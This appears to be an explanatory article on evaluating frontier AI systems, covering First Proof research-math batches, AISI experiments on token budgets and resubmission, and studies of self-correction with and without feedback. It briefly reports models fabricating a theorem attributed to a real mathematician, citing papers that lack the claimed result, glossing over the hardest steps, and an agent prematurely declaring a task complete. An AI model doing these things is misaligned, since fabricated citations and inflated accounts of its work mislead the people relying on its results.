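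Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself and prompted it to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. The other three were university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from UCLA, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers, with two or three on each. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, so the referees did not know which system had written which solution. The editors gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution with an error or gap got minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without the referee checking it again. A correct solution could not fall below minor revisions, however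 badly written it was. Solutions that received either of the first two verdicts count as solved.

| Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | reject | minor | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
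| 5. Stochastic equations | reject | flawless | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | flawless | no output | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | flawless | minor | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | reject | major | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | major | reject | reject |
| **Solved** | **5** | **6** | **5** | **1** |
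| **Model costs** | **$117** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$1,014** |

ProofCouncil's score has been reported as both six and seven. The graded score is six, the number of its solutions that the referees passed. It returned nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors until the harness ran out of time. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on the other nine problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* accordingly gave the best system "six or seven". First Proof (2026) later announced that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October were two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven. The seventh is a reasonable guess that ProofCouncil would have solved problem 6 without the errors.

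According to a footnote in *First Proof Second Batch*, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's flawless solution to problem 6 came from a separate retry, a small inconsistency in the one-shot rule. If ProofCouncil had also had a retry, its lead over the single query might have been two problems instead of one. Momus's developers found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls, so its score of one is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

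Problems 3 and 5 are the most informative rows in the table because ProofCouncil solved them and its main model, queried directly, did not. Problem 5 asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run state. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer misquoted a published result at the crucial step, presenting it as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. ProofCouncil found a correct proof using a different approach from the human one, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

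Problem 3 is less clear-cut because nobody has the complete answer. The task is to find every probability for which an inequality always holds. The human proof covers only probabilities below $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which the referees found correct and new.

Extra computing did not reliably help. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as the direct queries and solved the same five problems. On problem 3, both systems' proofs relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the papers they cited for them. The harness's mistake apparently came from its model, and none of its internal checks caught it.

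No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer relied on a made-up theorem that was equivalent to the problem and was attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The referees often saw a milder version of this, in which solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest ones by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the result.

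### How ProofCouncil uses its one shot

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built the system in *ProofCouncil* around two roles, an author and a critic. In Batch 2, GPT-5.5 Pro played both. The author, which can run code and search the web, writes a proof and keeps a separate file of notes, including failed ideas, so that a later round can pick up where it stopped. The critic reads the proof and lists gaps and errors, and the author revises.

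A critic that has followed a proof through several drafts may become too lenient, so ProofCouncil wipes the critic's memory every three rounds. When a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also read it. The system counts the problem as solved only if the fresh critic agrees and the author has marked the proof as ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches its limit on rounds, money or time.

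The author can also put a specific question to a council of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro), which answer without seeing each other's replies. It can send calculations to an agent with mathematical software. In several cases this agent found a counterexample to a claim in the draft, so the author could drop the claim before any referee saw it.

The fresh critic was most useful on problem 10, where it rejected the draft every time while the critic with memory accepted it in seven rounds. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. But on problem 8 a critic accepted a proof whose central claim had no support, and on problem 3 the critic rejected every version of the solution that the referees later passed. The agents in FrontierMath Erdős could test drafts against a proof checker, but ProofCouncil can only use other language models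 to check its drafts.

ProofCouncil cost far more to run on some problems than on others. Problems 7 and 9 cost $44 and $36, while problem 3 cost $712 and problem 4, which it did not solve, cost $951. A direct query cost between $8 and $16 on every problem. Schmitt and colleagues found in earlier runs that the system often got stuck repeatedly patching one flaw without getting closer to a complete proof. They suggest running several author and critic pairs in parallel, which would try more approaches but cost much more.

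### Batch 3: seven for $36, nine for $1,888

First Proof tested five systems in early October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The negative scores favored leaving a problem blank over submitting a bad proof.

GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version along with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the scores down by problem. Astra missed three problems that ProofCouncil solved, and it scored 0.67 on the one ProofCouncil missed, which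 was about geodesic boundaries.

MerLean, another harness, solved only four problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), it ran on GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. If MerLean had been the only system to use Astra, its six failures might have seemed to show what Astra cannot do, but Astra solved at least three of those six problems on its own. The scores don't show why MerLean did worse. It may have given important work to Sol, discarded good drafts, or had bad luck, since it had only one run per problem.

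Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and submitted nothing on some of the others. Those blanks count as unsolved, but they show even less about the model's ability than a wrong proof would, because the system may have had nothing useful or may have had a promising draft that fell short of its own standard for submission. Leaving the problem blank is sensible in both cases under rules that penalize wrong answers.

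The fifth system, Humanize, ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its run cost about 2,000 dollars. It solved none of the problems, and all its solutions contained major errors. The reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. In this combination, a large budget and a harness did not make up for the weaker model.

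### Comparing the results

The scores for direct queries rose from two to five to seven, but this doesn't establish a trend, since each batch had new problems and the rules for judging them changed. In February, the person who had set a question commented on the best of several answers, and by October independent referees were scoring one answer from each system. Ten problems is also a small sample. If they were a random draw from similar problems, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent, and five with a rate from 19 to 81 percent.

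The improvement is still probably real. The permitted length of the human proofs rose from about five pages to 12, which should have made the problems harder, if anything, and the cost of the direct queries fell by more than two-thirds between June and October. Newer models presumably account for much of the improvement, so the change from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra can't show how many of the problems failed in February GPT-5.2 Pro could have solved with more attempts.

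Comparisons within a batch are more useful for that purpose, since the systems worked on the same problems at the same time. Over the second and third batches, ProofCouncil solved five problems on which a direct query to one of its main models, or to a closely related model, had failed. Those five failures therefore did not mark the limit of what AI systems of the time could do. It is less certain whether the single model could have solved the problems, because ProofCouncil uses several models. On problem 3 in Batch 2, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested one of the correct directions, which makes it harder to tell how much credit the harness deserves.

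Plain retries might have achieved the same thing. First Proof could have run GPT-6 Astra on the whole batch about 52 times for the 1,888 dollars that ProofCouncil cost in October. Nobody ran that comparison, and it would be hard to grade because mathematicians would have to read up to 520 proofs. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of Batch 2 was "how hard it is to check these solutions". First Proof's formal batches have only one graded answer per system on each problem, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent.

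First Proof's problems also differ from most research problems because somebody already knows a fairly short proof of each one. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians, most of them at ETH Zurich. Of the 21 answers that the mathematicians had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two looked promising and eight contained useful partial progress. The team was still adjusting the system during these runs, so the comparison is rough, but a success rate from First Proof probably overstates how often such a system would solve an open problem.

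Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, has since tried both of the later batches. Jiang and colleagues report that it fully solved nine problems in each, including problem 4 from Batch 2, which none of the four official entrants had solved. These results warrant more caution than the official ones because the human solutions were already public when Ansatz ran, and a language model rather than experts judged its proofs.

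The problem Ansatz missed in Batch 3 was the one on geodesic boundaries, which ProofCouncil had also missed. Ansatz worked on it for about nine hours and used roughly 83 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra had solved it with one query, in a run that averaged $3.60 per problem.

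## How much do larger budgets and repeated submissions raise scores?

Ansatz's failure on the geodesic boundaries problem shows that a larger budget doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps in general by giving six models far larger budgets than usual and letting them keep submitting answers. The larger budgets raised scores by about 12 percentage points on two of five benchmarks and by about one point or less on the other three. Submitting more than once raised scores on all five, by 6 to 17 points.

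### The AISI experiment

Three of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same simple harness. The benchmarks were TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software engineering tasks), FrontierMath (12 of its public problems), HealthBench (100 difficult medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (100 academic questions). Each model ran each task ten times, five with correctness feedback and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per run.

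A run could use up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other benchmarks. These totals include the text the model reads. Because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, a run of 10 million tokens contains far less than 10 million tokens of new reasoning. When the context reached 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. The software ended a run early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row.

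McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing data from two cybersecurity tests in which the models were always told whether their submissions were correct. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, using up to 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. These data appear in the results on budgets but not in those on repeated submissions.

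The main results are cumulative success curves. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task, and three of them reach a correct answer, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. Its cumulative success is 20 percent at 0.4 million tokens, 40 percent at 2 million and 60 percent from 6 million onwards. In general, if run $i$ earns the score $s_i$ and first reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the curve for $N$ runs is

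$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the run has reached its score by $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. A run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall.

McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve to have reached a plateau when it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget, where the threshold is a gain of 0.3 points. This test is strict. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, two new successes during that doubling, out of 500 runs, are enough for a curve to count as still rising, and on the 12 FrontierMath problems one new success is enough.

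The curves' scores at small budgets also come from runs that had a large budget. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, points out that this is valid only if a system's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. A model told to finish within a million tokens might submit an answer sooner, so the curves may somewhat exaggerate how much the extra budget adds.

### Gains from larger budgets

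The table compares the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with the ones in the experiment. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
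| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the experiment raised its budget by only 37 percent. Its scores were rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The usual budget is also a rough estimate. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues based their estimate on the longest limit for any task, 3.3 hours, although the median is 15 minutes. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, starts from a lower budget and reports that increasing it from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

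Readers often can't tell what budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

On HealthBench, the clearest case of a budget that was already large enough, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but McFadyen and colleagues note that the automatic marking or the harness could also be responsible. They tested one harness, so the result shows only that more tokens didn't help in that set-up.

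The FrontierMath gain is less certain than the others, because 11.7 points on a set of 12 problems means each model solved only about 1.4 more problems on average. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the newer ones, most of which kept improving.

The evidence from cybersecurity is stronger. Scores for all ten models that AISI tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, and about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

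AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so failures on those tasks are particularly weak evidence of inability. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, leading models could achieve an 80 percent success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could achieve the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

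Evaluators also find large differences when they set the budget in money and run every task separately at each level. On the *APEX-Accounting* benchmark (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8 percent with a limit of one dollar per task and 55.2 percent with a limit of 50 dollars. Fable 5 is expensive, so a dollar buys few tokens, and it scored zero on 39 percent of the tasks at that limit. Cheaper models gained less from the higher limit, so a low limit can change which model looks best. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found the same for four smaller models with limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens.

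Cost is a good reason for evaluators to limit budgets. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many coding benchmarks cap spending at one to ten dollars per task, but one run on MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, cost 2,600 dollars and lasted 19 days. MirrorCode asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens per attempt for its leaderboard. Even with budgets this large, the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 56 percent of the tasks.

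Agents can fail without running out of budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to build a cheap system that could do a large job as well as the agent's own model when it answers directly. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete and stopped. One agent opened an input file with millions of entries, overlooked a warning that the display was cut short, and concluded there were only 49. It answered those 49 and stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left. When the researchers let the agents overrun their budgets, most of the performance shortfall remained.

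### Gains from submitting again

Allowing more submissions raised scores on every benchmark. The next table gives the difference between the share of runs with a correct first submission and the share with any correct submission.

| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
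| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

(HealthBench gives partial credit, so here an answer counts as correct if it scores above the median of 0.38.)

Further submissions raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench by about 14 points each, but larger budgets added almost nothing. Both can be true because models made 90 percent of the gain from resubmitting within three or four submissions, mostly before they had used up a normal budget. The budget curves include those submissions from the start, so the gains in the first table are in addition to this gain. An evaluation that accepts only one answer would miss the 14 points from resubmitting, however many tokens it allowed.

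The one-answer score might be a little higher than the first-submission score in this experiment, since a model may check its work more carefully when told it can't submit again. A one-answer rule would then lower scores somewhat less than the table suggests.

Correctness feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant on SWE-Bench Pro, and the other three benchmarks showed no clear effect. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from the information in the verdicts rather than the model's own ability. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the gain. McFadyen and colleagues checked the language model that marked the answers against two stronger models and found that it had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers. It had also rejected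 22 of 184 correct answers, so the feedback sometimes marked a right answer as wrong.

Without feedback, models usually started repeating an answer before they used up their token budget. This repetition ended between 92 and 100 percent of these runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Runs often used the whole budget only on TerminalBench, where about a third did. A plateau in scores can therefore mean that a model has settled on an answer, right or wrong, and a prompt or harness that pushed it towards other approaches might still raise its score.

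### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all on one run or give ten runs a million each. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail, while the long run has a chance. But if a model often starts with a bad approach and never abandons it, ten fresh starts are better.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total budget, counting a task as solved by the short runs if any of them solved it (pass@10). The last column shows roughly how large the total budget had to be before the ten short runs did better than the long one.

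| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

The two benchmarks with large gains consist of questions that a model answers without tools, so a short run is long enough for a serious try. On the other three, the model has to write and run code, and splitting the budget can leave each run too short. The long run also works partly like several tries, since the model could change its approach after each submission.

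Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although each problem there is worth eight points. Newer models gain less partly because they solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for the restarts to add. McFadyen and colleagues also think that newer models make better use of a long run, so they lose more when it is cut short.

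In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why that might have changed. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have improved with more computing only up to about the amount they used per task in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because AI companies don't publish how much computing each training task used.

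The best way to divide a budget also varied in other experiments. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick answers from a small Qwen model with one answer from a version trained to reason at length. The eight answers did slightly better on one coding benchmark, slightly worse on another and about equally well on a third.

It may also be possible to combine the two approaches. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model work on long tasks where a program could score every result. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where they made that comparison. They explain that a team does better on average than a lone agent, and ten teams still give ten chances of an unusually good result.

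None of these experiments shows whether plain retries would have matched ProofCouncil on First Proof's third batch. McFadyen and colleagues cut each run to a tenth of the full budget, but each retry on First Proof could have run to its normal length.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks the older one couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens for them. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes one-off successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs. A model that used to solve a task in two runs out of five and now solves it in all five has improved its reliability but not its reach.

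Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on capture-the-flag, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by 10 points or less on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

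Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but it did not clearly need fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The gains in reach suggest that newer models aren't only more efficient and that older ones often can't catch up with a larger budget, at least with this harness. The older models had the same large budgets and still failed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score on The Last Ones despite a limit of up to 100 million tokens. These failures are much stronger evidence of inability than a failure under a normal budget, but they don't prove it, since ten failed runs don't rule out a low success rate.

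Tests with small budgets also understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. In a March 2026 experiment, AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models kept improving on cybersecurity tasks at large budgets, while older ones gained less. AISI later estimated that progress over the past year, measured by the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete, looks about 60 percent faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

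This pattern may not hold for every kind of task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but found no consistent trend in how much each extra token adds. In the AISI experiment, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but there was little or no trend on the other three benchmarks.

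AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. So when the newest model fails a task, an older one may still be able to solve it.

### When nobody picks out the best answer

McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission. For runs without feedback, this overstates the result a user would get, because the user isn't told which submission is best.

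When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

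When a benchmark scores the final answer, the benefit of a larger budget can disappear. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. At each budget, the agent started afresh and had to keep working until the budget ran out. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. Two alternatives, having the agent summarise its progress and giving it feedback from GPT-5, raised some scores but didn't prevent the levelling off.

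Li and colleagues also define a plateau very differently from McFadyen and colleagues, as the budget after which the next increase brings no statistically significant gain. For one Qwen model on search tasks, the plateau came at a context of 112,000 tokens. They ran each of 189 tasks only once at each budget, so a real gain of a few points could easily have gone undetected. Their test tends to place the plateau too early, while under the AISI test one or two late successes can make a curve count as still rising.

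The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. An agent that works longer is more likely to produce a correct answer at some point, which is what the AISI curves measure, but working longer doesn't reliably make its last answer correct. Li and colleagues found the same gap with repeated runs. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half on average, but the agents often failed to pick the correct answer.

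In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much five cheap models gain when the model, or a simple rule, has to choose the final answer. On mathematics problems, writing three answers and picking one raised the average score by 4.0 points. On programming tasks, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the published examples raised it by 6.2 points. But when the model wrote three programs and judged them itself, the score fell by 8.6 points.

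Most of that loss came from a fault in the procedure. The judging step often returned no usable choice, and the software then submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program instead would have turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain. On tasks where agents operated apps or a command line, none of the methods raised the average, but many of those runs broke down before the agent carried out any plan.

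GLM-5, one of the five models, wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 programming tasks. When it chose from its programs using its own judgments, 55 submissions were correct. Choosing from the same programs using the published examples would have produced 87 correct submissions.

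## Does revision reveal ability, or does the feedback supply it?

The published examples helped GLM-5 choose between its programs because they contained information about the right answer that the model had not produced. Even the word "wrong" gives some information. Suppose a program guesses at random on a four-option question, never repeating an option, and the evaluator says "wrong, try again" after each miss. Its chance of having found the answer is 25 percent after one try, 50 percent after two, 75 percent after three and 100 percent after four, even though it is no better at the subject than when it started.

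How much a verdict gives away depends on how likely the rejected answer seemed. If an answer had probability $q$, learning that it is wrong multiplies the probability of every remaining answer by $1/(1-q)$. Measured in bits, the information gained is

$$-\log_2(1-q)$$

On the four-option question, the first "wrong" provides 0.42 bits of information, the second 0.58 and the third 1. The total is two bits, exactly enough to identify one option out of four.

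If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and every number seems equally likely to a model, being told "wrong" once gives it only about 0.0014 bits of information. If the model then finds the right number, it can't have got it from the verdict, although the verdict prompted it to keep working. A model that had narrowed the answer down to two equally likely numbers would get one bit from "wrong", but it would have done the narrowing itself. Success after a few verdicts is therefore weak evidence of ability on multiple-choice questions and much stronger evidence when the answer is hard to guess.

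### From a verdict to a hint

Feedback can reveal much more than whether an answer is correct. Suppose a program should count the distinct values in a list but counts repeated values twice.

| Feedback | Example | What the person giving it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Check your answer again." | Nothing |
| Verdict | "That is wrong." | The answer, or a way to check it |
| Failing test | "For 3, 3, 5 you returned 3 instead of 2." | A set of tests |
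| Located error | "The mistake is in the counting loop." | An understanding of the attempt |
| Expert's hint | "Keep a record of the values you have already counted." | A solution, or the skill to find one |

This order is approximate. For instance, a failing test reveals the answer to one case, and a model can pass that test by writing the answer into its program.

*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) divides hints about code into six levels, from describing only the symptom to indicating the direction of the repair. A model gets a more direct hint only if it remains stuck. Without this control, the same model might succeed in a run with a direct hint and fail in a run with a vague one, so the score would partly measure the hints.

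Finding an error and fixing it can be separate abilities. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time generally struggled to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but scored higher on all five tasks when told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models had trouble finding the first error in a wrong solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

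### Revision without feedback

Early papers on self-correction reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that some of these experiments had used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was correct, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's score on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent after up to two revisions. Without it, the score fell to 80.0 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can lead it to abandon a correct one.

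Huang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's revisions with random guesses. GPT-4 had got 18 percent of the questions wrong. Guessing among the four remaining options would fix a quarter of those, or 4.5 percentage points, and a second round would fix a third of the rest, another 4.5 points. That would raise accuracy to 91 percent, which is higher than GPT-4 scored when it revised its own answers with the same answer key.

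Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles with too many possible answers to solve by elimination. In one type, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16 of 100 puzzles when it answered only once, but only two when it checked and revised its own work for up to 15 rounds. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

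When a reliable program checked GPT-4's answers and told it only whether they were correct, GPT-4 solved 38 puzzles. It solved 40 when the researchers asked the same question up to 15 times, without showing it its earlier answers, and let the program pick out a correct one. The gain on this puzzle came from many guesses and a good checker.

Stechly and colleagues draw the same conclusion overall, but their results on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, are a large exception. GPT-4 solved 68 percent of those problems when given fifteen fresh tries, 60 percent when told only whether each plan was correct, and 87 percent when told the first error in each plan. It could often repair a plan once it was told which step was impossible.

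Some models newer than GPT-4 have also failed to gain from rereading their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed models their earlier answers to four-option mathematics questions and asked whether they agreed. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8 to 96.4 percent. For five older models, they compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch, on these questions and on a set about the order of events. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference, one showed a small gain and one a small loss.

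Tao and colleagues explain this with information theory. They argue that a model's first answer contains no information about the truth beyond what was already in the question and the model, so rereading it can't reduce the uncertainty. By that reasoning, the people in the same experiment shouldn't have improved either, since they also had only the question and an earlier answer, but their average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent. Someone who rechecks a long sum gets no new information, but may still find a mistake. The experiment shows that these models gained nothing from one kind of prompt, which asked for only a sentence or two of explanation, not that self-revision must fail.

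Small measured effects of self-correction may not reflect changes in reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in models with up to 12 billion parameters, most of the apparent effect came from changes in answer format, which affected whether the grading software could read the answer.

More rounds of revision can improve an answer or make it worse. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models work on each task for 12 turns, with instructions such as "improve it". On programming tasks, the better models were most often correct on the first turn (up to 90 percent for Claude Sonnet 4), and their success rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. But after the first turn, each model saw only its last answer and the instruction, so it may have lost track of what the program was supposed to do.

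On difficult mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 32.4 to 45.2 percent over the 12 turns. The most effective instruction was to explain each step in more detail, which brought Claude to 76 percent. But the same instruction brought Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, to 82 percent. That score is hard to believe on olympiad-level problems, and another language model marked the answers, so someone should check the marking before treating these gains as hidden ability.

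### RefineBench: revising with and without a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of revision directly. It tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identifies the main point of a passage. A response passes only if GPT-4.1, acting as judge, answers yes to every question.

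Each model had five turns. In self-revision, it received no feedback and could change its answer or stop. In guided revision, it saw the checklist items that its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | After self-revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
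| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Self-revision hardly helped any of the 34 models, although a few did better in particular fields. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gained 7.8 points on law. Guided revision helped all of them, but the small Llama model still failed most of the problems, so turning a list of faults into a good answer takes some ability.

Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist without a verdict on its answer, and it scored 75.8 percent. About 46 of the 65 points it gained in guided revision therefore did not depend on being told what it had got wrong. They conclude that models can often fix an answer but fail to identify what needs fixing.

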